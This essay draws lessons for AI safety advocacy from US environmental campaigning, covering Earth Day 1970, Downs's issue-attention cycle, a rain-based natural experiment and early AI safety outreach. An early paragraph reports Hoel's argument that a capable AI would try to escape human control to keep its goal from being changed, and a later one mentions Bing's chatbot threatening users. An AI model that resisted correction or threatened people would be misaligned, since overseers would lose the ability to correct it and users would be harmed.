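# What the history of environmental campaigning suggests about building public support for AI safety

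## What is a public constituency, and how can environmental history bear on AI safety?

A public constituency is a group of people outside government and industry who care enough about an issue to vote, give money, organise or protest over it, so politicians have to take them into account. Environmental protection gained one in the United States around the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, when people across the country joined demonstrations and teach-ins. Congress passed much of the country's basic environmental law in the years that followed. People who want stricter control of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about whether to build a constituency of their own. Supporters of a mass movement see this history as a model, while sceptics fear that AI will divide Republicans and Democrats as climate change later did.

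AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Engineers build a modern AI model by training a very large neural network on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully explain how the finished network arrives at its answers. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel explains the worry about control in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, a February 2023 essay in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that a highly capable system has a reason to escape human control whatever its goal, because people might give it a new goal that would interfere with the old one. Hoel thinks that a system far more intelligent than people could kill everyone. This is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others in the field worry more about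 how people will use AI, for example to hack or to prop up dictatorships.

For most of its history, the AI safety field has followed an inside strategy, seeking change through experts, officials, lobbying and jobs in government or companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, lists what this approach had won by then. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain set up an institute that tests leading companies' models, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency requirements. But President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. An outside strategy works through public pressure, such as protest, elections, boycotts and mass membership. A campaign can pursue both strategies, as the big American environmental groups do.

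### Agreement and salience

Polls can make a constituency look larger than it is. They usually measure which side people take, but a politician also needs to know the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to people compared with other issues. In *Maintaining Presence* (2005), Christopher Bosso and Deborah Guber show that opinion and salience can differ widely. In March 2004, 62 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they worried a great deal or a fair amount about the quality of the environment. That autumn, when pollsters asked an open question about the country's most important problem, 2 per cent named the environment, about the same as in most surveys of the previous thirty years. George W. Bush, whom environmental groups considered their worst enemy, won re-election that November, and his environmental record did him little harm. Few voters had followed it. In April 2001, only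 28 per cent knew that he had decided against limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, a decision most people disliked once a pollster described it.

Climate change ranked low even among Americans' environmental worries. In Gallup's polls, more than 80 per cent worried about air pollution, water pollution and toxic waste, while roughly 55 per cent worried about global warming in most years. The political scientists Ansolabehere and Konisky, who surveyed Americans over a decade, found that large majorities were concerned about climate change but few were willing to spend much to deal with it.

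Low salience need not mean indifference. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* suggests that once nearly everyone agreed that the environment should be clean, people left the means to their elected representatives and turned to other things. This is reasonable as long as the representatives do what voters assume they are doing. But a company facing an expensive rule will follow every stage of its drafting, and the average voter will not. The legal scholar Schroeder (2009) therefore argued that a broad public must mobilise and stay mobilised to beat special interests, and that this typically happens when people feel that inaction threatens them or their families.

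Polls about AI need the same caution. According to Transformer, the latest survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 72 per cent of the public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62 per cent in 2023. This shows agreement, but a member of parliament cannot tell from it how many people would change their vote over the issue.

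### Who draws the comparison

Hoel made the best-known case for copying the environmental movement in *I am Bing, and I am evil*, published a week before the essay on control. Microsoft had just released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that threatened some of its users. Hoel argued that nuclear weapons and climate change had both threatened humanity as a whole, and that collective action had kept both within bounds, though only barely (he graded the performance a D). He pointed out that someone who understood the danger of climate change in 1970 could have listed excellent reasons why nations would never coordinate, and would have had no workable plan, yet "the correct move was activism." He urged AI safety advocates to look at what works for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage", and to leave detailed plans for later.

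He also thought AI was an easier target than energy, because only a handful of companies could then afford to build the leading systems, and companies hate bad publicity. He rejected violence outright but was less settled on disruptive protest. He hated seeing climate activists throw tomato soup at a van Gogh and said that targeting beloved paintings was probably self-defeating, but he then recommended throwing soup at OpenAI's doors.

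The argument is weakest where it moves from activism to results. Hoel credits collective action with bringing the forecast for 2100 down to around 3°C of warming, but cheaper technology also contributed. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) estimates that a solar panel cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023. Campaigners can claim some credit for the fall in price, since governments subsidised clean energy partly under their pressure, but nobody knows how much. Hoel's evidence that pressure on AI companies had already worked is even weaker. He pointed to a statement that OpenAI released just after the Bing episode, but the timing alone cannot show why the company released it.

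Second Thoughts draws nearly the opposite advice from the same climate history. It recommends avoiding panic, keeping the message hopeful, and spending years building organisations and relationships with people in power. It credits groups that took this approach with the careful drafting of the Inflation Reduction Act, the large American climate spending law of 2022. But it also attributes the law's size to decades of work on public opinion, so the essay does not argue for working only with experts.

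Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, was more interested in what went wrong. In *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (2024), he wrote that AI safety feels to him like environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s. He meant that the movement is young and most of the public is undecided, though polls suggest latent support that advocates could develop. A great deal of legislation soon followed the environmentalism of the 1960s, while climate change after the 1980s became the subject of decades of partisan conflict, which Heninger thinks different choices could have avoided.

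By 2026 the comparison was also coming from the climate movement. In *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning* (2026), Bill McKibben called for a movement against AI, arguing that the technology intrudes on the activities that give people's lives meaning. His concern is quite different from Hoel's fear of extinction, and a movement that included both men would have to decide what to demand. According to Transformer, the writer Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that such a broad coalition would confuse the policy debate with misguided proposals.

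### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), published two years after the first Earth Day, the economist Anthony Downs asked how long the public's new interest in the environment would last. He observed that concern had grown much faster than the environment had changed. This led him to propose that public alarm over a domestic problem follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom that has little to do with how bad the problem is. He called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

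In the pre-problem stage, the problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Downs thought that conditions are usually worse at this point than they are later, when people start to care. The second stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic series of events frightens the public, but people are also confident that the country can fix the problem soon and without rearranging itself, an attitude Downs considered very American. In the third stage, people gradually realize that a real solution would take a great deal of money and also take away something many of them enjoy. Cars cause much of the smog, for instance, and millions of people like driving them.

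Interest then declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and others get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own stage of discovery. The original issue moves into the post-problem stage, a "twilight realm" of weaker attention with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that government created at the height of concern almost always survive, so the problem does not go back to where it started. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the War on Poverty, which was still operating after poverty had faded as a public issue.

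Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it harmed a minority, arose from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and had no lasting power to excite the public. Loss of control over AI fits the first condition awkwardly, because nobody suffers from it yet and everyone might. It fits the second well. According to the conservative blog Power Line, Downs expected the cycle for ecology to run longer than most.

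Downs based all this on his impressions. B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They recorded each time the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted the 2,071 events by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. The environment had no events before the 1960s, 11 in that decade and 22 from 1970 to mid-1982. In the five areas where they found a marked rise, among them welfare and education, activity averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs on the point that matters most to campaigners, but the environment was not one of the five, because its peak came too late for the data to show what followed. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that a new organisation does not always mean a new policy.

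They also found that Downs left it unclear whether the public learns the cost of a solution before or after government acts. If Congress acts while people are enthusiastic, then by the time they lose interest there is an agency with a budget, and its staff and beneficiaries will defend it. If people learn the cost first, there may be no agency to defend. Hoel's advice to leave the plans for later therefore looks risky, because a campaign that raises the alarm with no bill ready could miss the period when public enthusiasm is highest.

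Some observers thought the decline was rougher than Downs had described. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1995) complained that journalists now discussed the environment on only one obligatory day a year. In her version of the cycle, reporters first exaggerate the danger, drawing on the most extreme voices they can find, then look for doubters once everyone is frightened. She expected the subject to become fashionable again.

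### What counts as success

If attention comes and goes like this, crowds and headlines are a poor measure of what a campaign has achieved. A better measure is durable policy influence, meaning policy that a government enacts and enforces, and that still stands after attention has faded and power has changed hands. Biden's executive order on AI was enacted but did not survive the change of power. A law can also stay on the books while the government quietly fails to enforce it. Bosso and Guber describe environmental groups fighting one court case after another in the early 2000s to make the Bush administration apply existing law. In the same period, wetland protections survived an attempt to loosen them. The federal Environmental Protection Agency proposed the change, but the White House ordered a retreat when the proposal met legal obstacles and opposition from state governments and moderate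 Republicans.

An account of a campaign should also cover the opposition it meets. Backlash is opposition that would have been weaker or absent without the campaign. Countermobilisation is an organised effort by industry or other opponents to defeat the campaign. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. In August 2025 backers from the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million, to support candidates who share its agenda and oppose those who do not. A year later Tyler Johnston, in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), reported that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying online attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston sympathises with the people under attack. Even if he is right about who was behind the attacks, the companies might have spent the money whatever the campaigners did.

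Opposition does the most lasting damage when it becomes a matter of party loyalty. In partisan polarisation, supporters of rival parties move towards opposite sides of an issue. This often follows elite cues, the signals from party leaders and other prominent figures that people use to learn which side their group takes. A movement can cause polarisation through mission creep, the gradual spread of its goals beyond their original purpose, when the added goals are identified with one party. A movement's most extreme groups may also raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which researchers call the radical flank effect.

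### What one movement's history can prove

Nobody can rerun the 1970s in the United States without the first Earth Day to see which laws Congress would have passed anyway, and several causes were at work together. Peters and Hogwood attribute the burst of new environmental and energy offices to both the environmental movement and the energy crisis. Between 2001 and 2004, concern about the environment fell from its highest level in a decade to record lows, but this coincided with the September 11 attacks, high petrol prices and rising unemployment. Someone who studied only the tactics of environmental groups in those years would probably have blamed those tactics for the decline.

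Successful movements leave laws and anniversaries behind, while failed ones leave very little, so anyone who collects tactics from famous campaigns will miss how often the same tactics failed. Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch of the campaign group PauseAI, told Transformer that he takes hope from the abolitionists, who won two decades after forming their committee against the slave trade. Heninger warns against learning too much from a single case, including his own, though he notes that wider research on social movements supports much of his advice. *The Case for Civil Disobedience for the AI Movement*, which draws on experience in climate campaigning, urges caution about copying methods from one movement to another, but also suggests that AI campaigners may need to break the law.

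For some questions there is better evidence than the history of one movement. In a natural experiment, chance affects similar places differently. For example, rain keeps people away from a demonstration in one town but not in another, and researchers compare what happens in the two towns afterwards. A long-run study of the first Earth Day uses the weather in this way. In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. This isolates the effect of the message, but answering a questionnaire is very different from voting. Comparisons between countries show how the same problem is handled under different parties and institutions. Heninger cites some countries in Europe and democratic East Asia where environmental protection did not become a partisan cause, so the American split was not inevitable. But those countries differ from the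 United States in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

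## How did the first Earth Day turn scattered concerns into a movement?

By 1970 Americans had been fighting smog, pesticides and the loss of open land for years, but hardly anyone treated these as one cause. The historian Adam Rome reports in *The Prehistory of Earth Day* (2013) that commentators began to speak of "the environmental movement" only in the months before Earth Day. The old conservation societies dealt with wildlife and wilderness, while groups such as Stamp Out Smog in Los Angeles fought air pollution and little else. The Environmental Defense Fund was a handful of lawyers and scientists who brought lawsuits. The Natural Resources Defense Council, now one of the country's largest environmental groups, was a month old on Earth Day.

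Other big demonstrations of the period grew out of smaller ones. The March on Washington in 1963 came after nine years of civil rights protest, and the 1969 Moratorium against the Vietnam War came after four years of rallies and marches. Earth Day had no such run-up, but it could draw on five groups of people who had become worried about the environment during the 1950s and 1960s, often for different reasons.

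### The five groups

Prosperity led liberal Democrats to environmental issues. After their party lost the presidential election of 1956, some of its intellectuals asked what liberalism could offer a country that was already rich. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith answered that government should now improve the quality of people's lives. A family that could afford a better car still could not buy clean air or an unspoilt river, so government would have to provide them. President Johnson embraced this idea and signed almost 300 conservation and beautification measures. As late as 1960, President Eisenhower had vetoed a clean-water bill because he considered water pollution "a uniquely local blight". Johnson's laws made it a federal responsibility, although the strongest pollution laws came later.

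Many scientists hesitated to campaign because they thought it would compromise their objectivity. The biologist Barry Commoner argued that scientists owed the public the facts it needed to make decisions. His first environmental cause was radioactive fallout from atomic tests, which settled on pasture and got into milk. In 1958 he and a group of women in St. Louis founded a committee that asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth for radiation tests. Four years later Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a bestseller about the dangers of pesticides, and many more biologists began to question their detachment. By Earth Day the biologist Paul Ehrlich had sold almost a million copies of *The Population Bomb*, in which he warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve if population growth continued.

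Middle-class women did much of the local campaigning. Hazel Henderson started Citizens for Clean Air by handing leaflets to other mothers while walking her baby in a New York park. The group soon had more than 20,000 members, about three-quarters of them women. In Idaho Falls, members of the League of Women Voters put a flyer about polluted drinking water into every restaurant menu in town. Most of these campaigners called themselves housewives and said they were protecting their homes and children, which gave them an accepted reason to enter politics. It did not always win them respect. When some Californian women objected to a new highway in 1966, a project engineer told one of them, "Get back in your kitchen, lady, and let me build my road!"

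Young people had grown up with the fear of nuclear war, and many had watched builders clear the woods where they played. Hippies admired nature and distrusted consumer goods. Even in 1970, many student radicals of the New Left dismissed environmentalism as a distraction from social justice. The Vietnam War persuaded some of them to take it seriously, because American forces had sprayed an eighth of that country with chemicals that strip the leaves from plants.

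The conservationists had the oldest organisations, some of which grew quickly. The Sierra Club had 7,000 members in 1950, when applicants still needed two members to endorse them, and more than 100,000 in 1970. The National Audubon Society, which protected birds, grew from 17,000 members to over 100,000. These groups were slower to take up new issues than to gain members. Audubon's president warned about the pesticide DDT in 1946, but the society did not take a stand against it until 1967, five years after *Silent Spring*.

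Two accidents in 1969 put environmental damage on the news. In January, oil from a well off Santa Barbara, California, leaked onto the beaches, and thousands of people in a normally Republican community joined rallies and pickets against the oil industry. The same year, an oil slick on Cleveland's Cuyahoga River caught fire (Hsu, 2020, *As Earth Day turns 50, its origins provide lessons*).

Rome says that Earth Day "helped to create the movement". He means that it gave the movement a name, convinced many Americans that smog, sprawl, pesticides and other problems were parts of one environmental crisis, and brought the five groups together. It did not supply the people, since memberships, federal laws and local campaigns were all multiplying before anyone had thought of Earth Day. A campaigner who hopes to repeat the event for another cause would need some equivalent of the twenty years of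 growth that came before it.

### A senator who gave up control

Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, had spent the 1960s trying to interest Congress in the environment. Only a handful of his colleagues cared, according to *The Spirit of the First Earth Day* (Lewis, 1990). In August 1969 Nelson went to see the damage at Santa Barbara, and on a flight during the trip he read a magazine article about teach-ins, events at which students and teachers debated the Vietnam War. He thought that if colleges all held environmental teach-ins on the same day, Congress would have to take notice.

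Nelson proposed the idea in a speech in Seattle that September. The wire services carried the story to newspapers across the country, and many readers started planning events at once, according to *Tracing Earth Day's Origins*, a history on the website Gaylord Nelson, Founder of Earth Day. Many letters came from schoolchildren, teachers, churches and community groups as well as colleges.

Fred Dutton, a veteran Democratic operative, drew up a plan to run the teach-in like an election campaign, with a manager, position papers, a standard curriculum, vetted student volunteers and an official song. Nelson took Dutton's advice about fundraising and office organisation but rejected the rest, according to *A Grassroots Movement*, on the same website. He told Americans to mark the day "in any way they want". He also asked Pete McCloskey, a Republican congressman from California, to be his co-chair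 so that the event would be bipartisan.

In November Nelson announced the date, 22 April 1970. The U.S. Senate's *Gaylord Nelson Promotes the First Earth Day* explains that it fell between spring break and final exams, when the weather was likely to be good, and on a Wednesday, when more students were on campus. Critics noticed that it was also Lenin's birthday, and Nelson replied that it was Saint Francis of Assisi's birthday as well.

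He hired Denis Hayes, a 25-year-old who dropped out of Harvard Kennedy School after one semester to take the job, to run the national office, according to the Harvard Gazette (2020). Hayes had come to Washington only to ask permission to organise a teach-in in Cambridge. His recruits were in their twenties and came from the civil rights, anti-war and feminist movements. Rome told the radio host Steve Curwood in *The History of Earth Day* (2026) that only one of them had any environmental experience. They already knew how to organise, and could learn about environmental problems such as sewage while doing the job.

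Their first difficulty was that the most active students were busy with the war and civil rights. Hayes told *Milwaukee Magazine* that he found the answer in Nelson's mail, most of which came from college-educated housewives. The staff dropped the word "teach-in", which they thought too academic, and asked the advertising writer Julian Koenig for alternatives. His suggestions included "Earth Day", which the staff first used on 18 January 1970 in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement that also asked for donations.

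The Earth Day office never had much money. The Nelson website puts its budget at $124,000 and Lewis at about $190,000. Early pledges included $25,000 from the Conservation Foundation, $15,000 from Nelson himself and $2,000 each from the United Auto Workers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. In February funds ran so low that Nelson considered closing the office. He thought the local organisers would succeed without it. A member of the office's board recalled in an article for Wisconsin's natural resources department that the staff "had to run to keep up" with the local organisers.

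Organisations that already had mailing lists helped to spread Earth Day. Nelson liked to say that it "organized itself", which is true as far as the national office is concerned but gives these organisations too little credit. The best example is the National Education Association, the big teachers' union. Rozanne Weissman, who worked in its public relations department, heard about the plan in October 1969 and sent a memo to the editors of the union's state journals. She later sent them an interview with Nelson, which reached hundreds of thousands of teachers along with ideas for lessons. Schools became the most common site of Earth Day events, although Nelson's original plan did not include them.

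Elsewhere, most of the organisers were new committees formed only for the occasion. School groups chose names like SLOP (Student League Opposing Pollution) and YUK (Youth Uncovering Crud). In Albuquerque, some 300 people marched with a mariachi band through one of the city's poorest neighbourhoods to a sewage plant. New York closed part of Fifth Avenue to cars for two hours, and demonstrators dragged a net full of dead fish along it, shouting "This could be you!" at passers-by. Congress took the day off so its members could speak back home. About two-thirds of them did, and many had to borrow a speech from Nelson or the Earth Day office.

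The usual figure of 20 million participants is a tally by the wire services, according to *Irish America*. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) gives 20 to 25 million. Twenty million was about 10 per cent of the roughly 203 million Americans counted in the 1970 census. Rome told Curwood that about an eighth of the population took part, which would be about 25 million people. Roughly 2,000 colleges and 10,000 high schools took part, according to an Associated Press count at the time. However, the Senate's history describes the 10,000 as primary and secondary schools, and Rome has put the number of colleges at 1,500.

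The 20 million total includes very different kinds of participation, from children who picked up litter with their class to adults who gave up a day's pay to march. The National Education Association estimated that 10 million students took part, which would be half of the total, and most of them would have been at school that Wednesday anyway.

### Organising as an education

Rome (2014), in *The Genius of Earth Day*, attributes Earth Day's lasting effect to the months of preparation. Nelson had left almost everything open, so each local committee had to settle basic questions for itself. Rome lists some of them in an essay for the history blog Process History: what counted as an environmental issue, whether the day should educate people or stage a protest, and whether to invite outside speakers, join forces with other movements, or refuse some people's money. Any of these questions could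 split a committee. Rome compares the organisers to small-business owners, who have to decide everything, rather than franchise managers, who carry out someone else's plan.

Speakers learned too, because most had never talked about the environment in public and had no old speech to reuse. There were more than 35,000 of them, according to KCRW's *The History of Earth Day*. Audiences argued over whether pollution was a nuisance or a threat to civilisation, and whether ordinary politics could deal with it. Rome thinks people who had worked through such questions were more likely to act on their answers, and that organisers ended the spring with skills, contacts and a sense of purpose.

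Many people involved in the first Earth Day found ways to continue the work. Some committees stayed together and lobbied for new laws. Others opened ecology centres, which often funded themselves by recycling, since local governments did not yet do it. Newspapers assigned reporters to the environment, and universities set up environmental studies programmes. Students who became interested in the environment in April 1970 could soon take a degree in the subject and then look for a job in it.

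Rome acknowledges that the openness had drawbacks. People went home without an agreed list of demands, and the event relied heavily on students, who mattered little to most politicians when the voting age was 21. He argues that both apparent weaknesses turned out to be strengths, because the environmental crisis needed many kinds of solution and because young people were still forming their values and could easily change their plans. This argument is a little convenient, since historians would probably have blamed the same two features if the movement had collapsed in 1971.

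Rome bases his claim about new activists largely on interviews with dozens of local organisers, and he was impressed by how many still worked for the cause. But organisers who lost interest in 1971 would be harder to find and would have less to say. It is also hard to know what those who stayed active would have done without Earth Day. Walt Pomeroy, a geology student in Albion, Michigan, led a clean-up of the Kalamazoo River that day. He went on to found a confederation that came to represent over 100 student environmental groups, and later became a regional vice president of the National Audubon Society. He called Earth Day the start of "a lifelong dedication to environmental causes". As Hungerman and Moorthy point out, a young man who volunteers to clean a river might have had that career anyway. Albion also gained a riverside park and a recycling centre, but many towns took similar steps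 in the early 1970s.

### The 1990 anniversary

Rome says he did not fully appreciate the first Earth Day until he compared it with the twentieth anniversary in 1990, the only later Earth Day with a national organising effort. Hayes again led the effort, this time with $3 million. That was 15 times the 1970 budget according to Lewis, or 24 times according to the Nelson website, although prices had more than tripled in between.

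It was run on lines that Dutton would have recognised.

Christina Desser, a lawyer and political strategist, managed the staff and described the effort as "a national political campaign without the politicians". She had a logo, a slogan, focus groups and an advertising coordinator who had created a campaign for Miller Lite beer. A consultant wanted Earth Day to be as famous as *Batman* was on its opening day. In a test mailing, the campaign asked a million people to pledge to recycle, save energy, buy greener products and vote for candidates who supported the environment.

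The organisers of the 1990 anniversary achieved all their immediate goals. Turnout in many big cities was far higher than in 1970, and 200,000 people came to a rally and concert at the Capitol in Washington. Rome puts the crowd in New York's Central Park at more than a million, while Sowards (2025), in *After Earth Day*, puts it at almost a quarter of a million. Many national environmental groups reached record membership in the next few years, and the pamphlet *50 Simple Things You Can Do to Save the Earth* sold more than 5 million copies. Yet Rome sees no second "environmental decade" after 1990, and Hayes has said that the anniversary had less impact than the original.

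Rome attributes the difference to the 1990 organisers trying to "enlist" people, whereas the first Earth Day had empowered them. Desser believed that the job in 1970 had been to tell people the environment was an issue, and that the job in 1990 was to get them to act. Rome thinks she misread 1970, when people acted because they had first thought the matter through. Sowards adds that by 1990 Earth Day had corporate sponsors, which emphasised individual actions such as recycling over stricter regulation.

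This comparison covers two events that differed in more than their management. Rome admits that the idea was no longer new by 1990. There were also large professional organisations by then, so keen young people could work for one and had less reason to start their own. That might explain much of what he observed. Still, the anniversary did not have a bigger effect than the original, even though it had more money, better publicity and bigger crowds.

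### Evidence from the weather

Interviews and anniversaries cannot show what would have happened without Earth Day, so Hungerman and Moorthy used that day's rain as a natural experiment. Much of the country had fine weather on 22 April 1970, but almost every state had some rain, and the Northeast and the northern plains had more than most. Rain keeps people at home, shortens outdoor events and gives local reporters less to cover. Few places marked the day again until 1990, which left nearly twenty years in which to compare the rainy places with the dry ones.

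Hungerman and Moorthy used a regression, which estimates how one thing varies with another while holding other things constant. They predicted a later outcome in each place from how much rain fell there on Earth Day. They held constant the region, the year of the measurement and, in the fuller versions, local characteristics from around 1970, such as income, education, poverty and race. They usually measured rain as the departure from a place's average for 22 April, because a town that is always wet in April may differ from a dry one in other ways. Rainy and dry places did not differ significantly overall on the local characteristics, as one would expect if the rain fell by chance.

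Hungerman and Moorthy measured attitudes using the General Social Survey, whose interviewers regularly asked Americans between 1977 and 1993 whether the country spent too little, too much or about the right amount on the environment. Among people who had been under 20 on Earth Day, 74 per cent said it spent too little. One standard deviation more rain that day (about 4 millimetres) was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in that share, or a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in opposition to spending. For people of all ages together, the relation disappeared once Hungerman and Moorthy controlled for the full list of local characteristics, but it held for those who had been under 20.

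The survey data record where people lived when they were interviewed, which complicates the findings because many had moved since they were 16. Hungerman and Moorthy found effects of similar size among those who had moved and those who had stayed, though the estimate for people from other states was too imprecise to be strong evidence. They suggest that newcomers picked up local attitudes, or that people who cared about the environment moved to places that shared their views.

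They then looked at carbon monoxide, much of which comes from cars. In counties with monitors, one standard deviation more rain on Earth Day was associated with an extra 0.115 parts per million of carbon monoxide (0.086 standard deviations) between 1970 and 1988. That is about 4% of the overall decline in carbon monoxide over the same period, which was about 2.8 parts per million. The difference did not become statistically significant until five years after Earth Day, perhaps because the schoolchildren of 1970 were not yet old enough to drive. Hungerman and Moorthy found no effect on ozone and several other pollutants, as they had expected, because wind can carry those pollutants for hundreds of miles.

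The most surprising result was that one standard deviation more rain went with a rise of 0.13 standard deviations in the share of babies born with a congenital abnormality between 1980 and 1988. About 1 per cent of babies had one, so the rise comes to roughly one extra case per thousand births. Hungerman and Moorthy found no such relation in provisional records from 1969 to 1971, which suggests that the rainy places did not have more birth defects to begin with. They also found no reliable effect on birthweight.

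Rain on other days mostly did not predict the same outcomes, which it should have done if rainy places differed from dry ones in some hidden way. When Hungerman and Moorthy repeated the analysis for the other days of April 1970, Earth Day stood out. They also tried 22 April in other years, and only 1970 gave consistent results. Finally, they compared the Earth Day estimates with estimates for rainy April days from 1968 to 1990, and reached much the same conclusions as with their ordinary significance tests.

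The comparison with other rainy days is important because rain falls on whole regions at once, so counties with the same weather are not independent observations. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this objection in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), before the Earth Day study appeared. He thought that 2,758 counties in such an analysis were worth more like five or ten independent observations. Simulations in *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) showed that standard tests can find nonexistent effects in up to 99 per cent of cases. Other rainy days have regional patterns too, so they make a fair benchmark.

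Weather may also change people's lives in ways unrelated to the event under study. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon counts 194 potential problems of this kind for research that relies on weather. The comparison with other April days helps here too, since a rainy Tuesday should have had the same side effects as a rainy Wednesday.

The rain's effect on turnout is much less certain. Hungerman and Moorthy had no local attendance figures, so they used a 1973 survey of about 1,300 young adults, 48 of whom said they had joined a demonstration in 1970. They estimate that 4 millimetres of rain lowered participation by slightly under one percentage point, but call the finding suggestive because the sample is small and the result changes with the details of the model. The respondents, who were high school seniors in 1965, were also in their early twenties on Earth Day, older than the group whose attitudes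 varied with the rain. A much larger survey covering Earth Days from 2002 to 2014 gives similar results.

Such a small change in attendance makes the later effects hard to explain. Hungerman and Moorthy calculate that one standard deviation of rain made a difference of about 8 per cent to carbon monoxide in 1975. People who had been under 20 on Earth Day were then a quarter of all drivers. If they alone were responsible, they would have had to change their emissions by about 30 per cent. Hungerman and Moorthy consider this plausible, because emissions from the average car fell by 40 per cent between 1970 and 1975. But if dry weather brought out an extra 1 per cent of young people, and all of them gave up driving for good, their age group's emissions would have fallen by only about 1 per cent.

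Either the effect spread well beyond the people who attended, perhaps through local newspapers and new recycling centres, or the estimate is too high. The estimate for birth defects raises the same doubt, since one extra case per thousand is an increase of about a tenth, which is a lot to attribute to rain on one day a decade earlier. The result for attitudes is easier to accept. It too is larger than the estimated change in attendance, but rain may have spoiled far more school events than a survey of people in their twenties could reveal.

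### Did Earth Day fade?

Downs used the environment as an example of an issue that gradually loses the public's attention, and later writers said that Earth Day itself soon faded from view. Hungerman and Moorthy present their findings as a correction to these accounts. But Downs was writing about how much attention people pay to an issue, and the survey's question about spending measured only which side they took.

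They also compared rainy places with dry ones at the same date, so they would have found the same result if interest had fallen everywhere after 1970 but slightly less in the dry places. The comparison could not measure Earth Day's effect on the country as a whole, because it excludes anything that affected wet and dry towns equally, such as national television coverage and federal laws. That television coverage may well have changed adults' minds. Lewis reports that in May 1971 a quarter of Americans called environmental protection an important goal, up from about 1 per cent in 1969, though a poll cannot separate the effect of Earth Day from that of everything else that happened in those two years.

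The attitude result does fit Rome's view that the day mattered most to the young, and it suggests that people who judge a campaign early can miss part of its effect. A child who picked up litter on Earth Day at age ten was only twelve when Downs published his article in 1972.

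## How did AI safety first reach the public, and how does that compare with Earth Day?

Gaylord Nelson wanted as many people as possible to take part in Earth Day, and Americans began planning events almost as soon as he proposed it. By contrast, people who worried about advanced AI spent roughly two decades writing mostly for researchers, donors and officials, and many of them thought wide publicity would make the danger worse.

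### Why early advocates avoided publicity

They worried about superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, and their main fear was that public or political attention might start a race to build it. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they hoped that a small group of very clever people with enough money and computing power could make the technology safe without anyone else's help. They also saw little point in explaining it to people who did not draft policy.

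Many advocates were pessimistic about politics too. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023 most of the community thought a global pause in AI development was unlikely. They prepared instead for a race in which a safety-minded company might get ahead and use its lead to study how to control the most advanced systems before its rivals caught up. This plan depends much more on allies inside AI companies than on mass public support.

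Events soon gave some support to the fear of a race. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the risk of extinction that became a *New York Times* bestseller. Transformer reports that it helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and concludes that the early caution was not paranoid. But OpenAI's founders were wealthy technologists and leading researchers, the people advocates were trying to reach, so keeping the public out of the discussion would not have excluded them.

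### What the experts achieved

When advocates did address the public, they usually wrote open letters. The first important one came out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed it (Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). The signatories called for AI to be safe and beneficial and set out a research agenda, but did not ask anyone to stop building AI. That July, AI and robotics researchers published another letter, about weapons that can choose and kill targets on their own. Eventually, 4,500 people in those fields signed it.

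Belfield credits activism by AI experts with real results, including contributions to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and within months Google announced it would not renew the contract. Belfield thinks experts are most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, when they have access to the people in charge, and when they largely agree. AI researchers were also so scarce that their employers could not easily replace them. He expected their influence to shrink as AI became more political.

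Some of these achievements look less impressive now. Other contractors continued Project Maven. Belfield also listed OpenAI among the research groups the AI community had set up to shape the technology's effects on society. A few years later, OpenAI was leading the race that early advocates had feared.

By 2024 some insiders had doubts about the whole approach. Transformer reports that in a survey that year, 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's big mistakes, mainly insularity and overly theoretical arguments. One of them, Daniel Filan, suggested imagining that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Another, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the field relied too heavily on fundraising and back-room deals, which outsiders could easily mistake for a pursuit of power.

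Seventeen people are too few to represent a whole field, and they were judging the inside strategy after the race had started. It is also unclear who would have listened to a public campaign in 2015, when most people had never used anything like the systems that worried advocates.

### The letters of 2023 and the start of PauseAI

That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Alexander, the community decided that a global pause was more achievable than it had thought. The race had also begun, so staying quiet could no longer prevent it.

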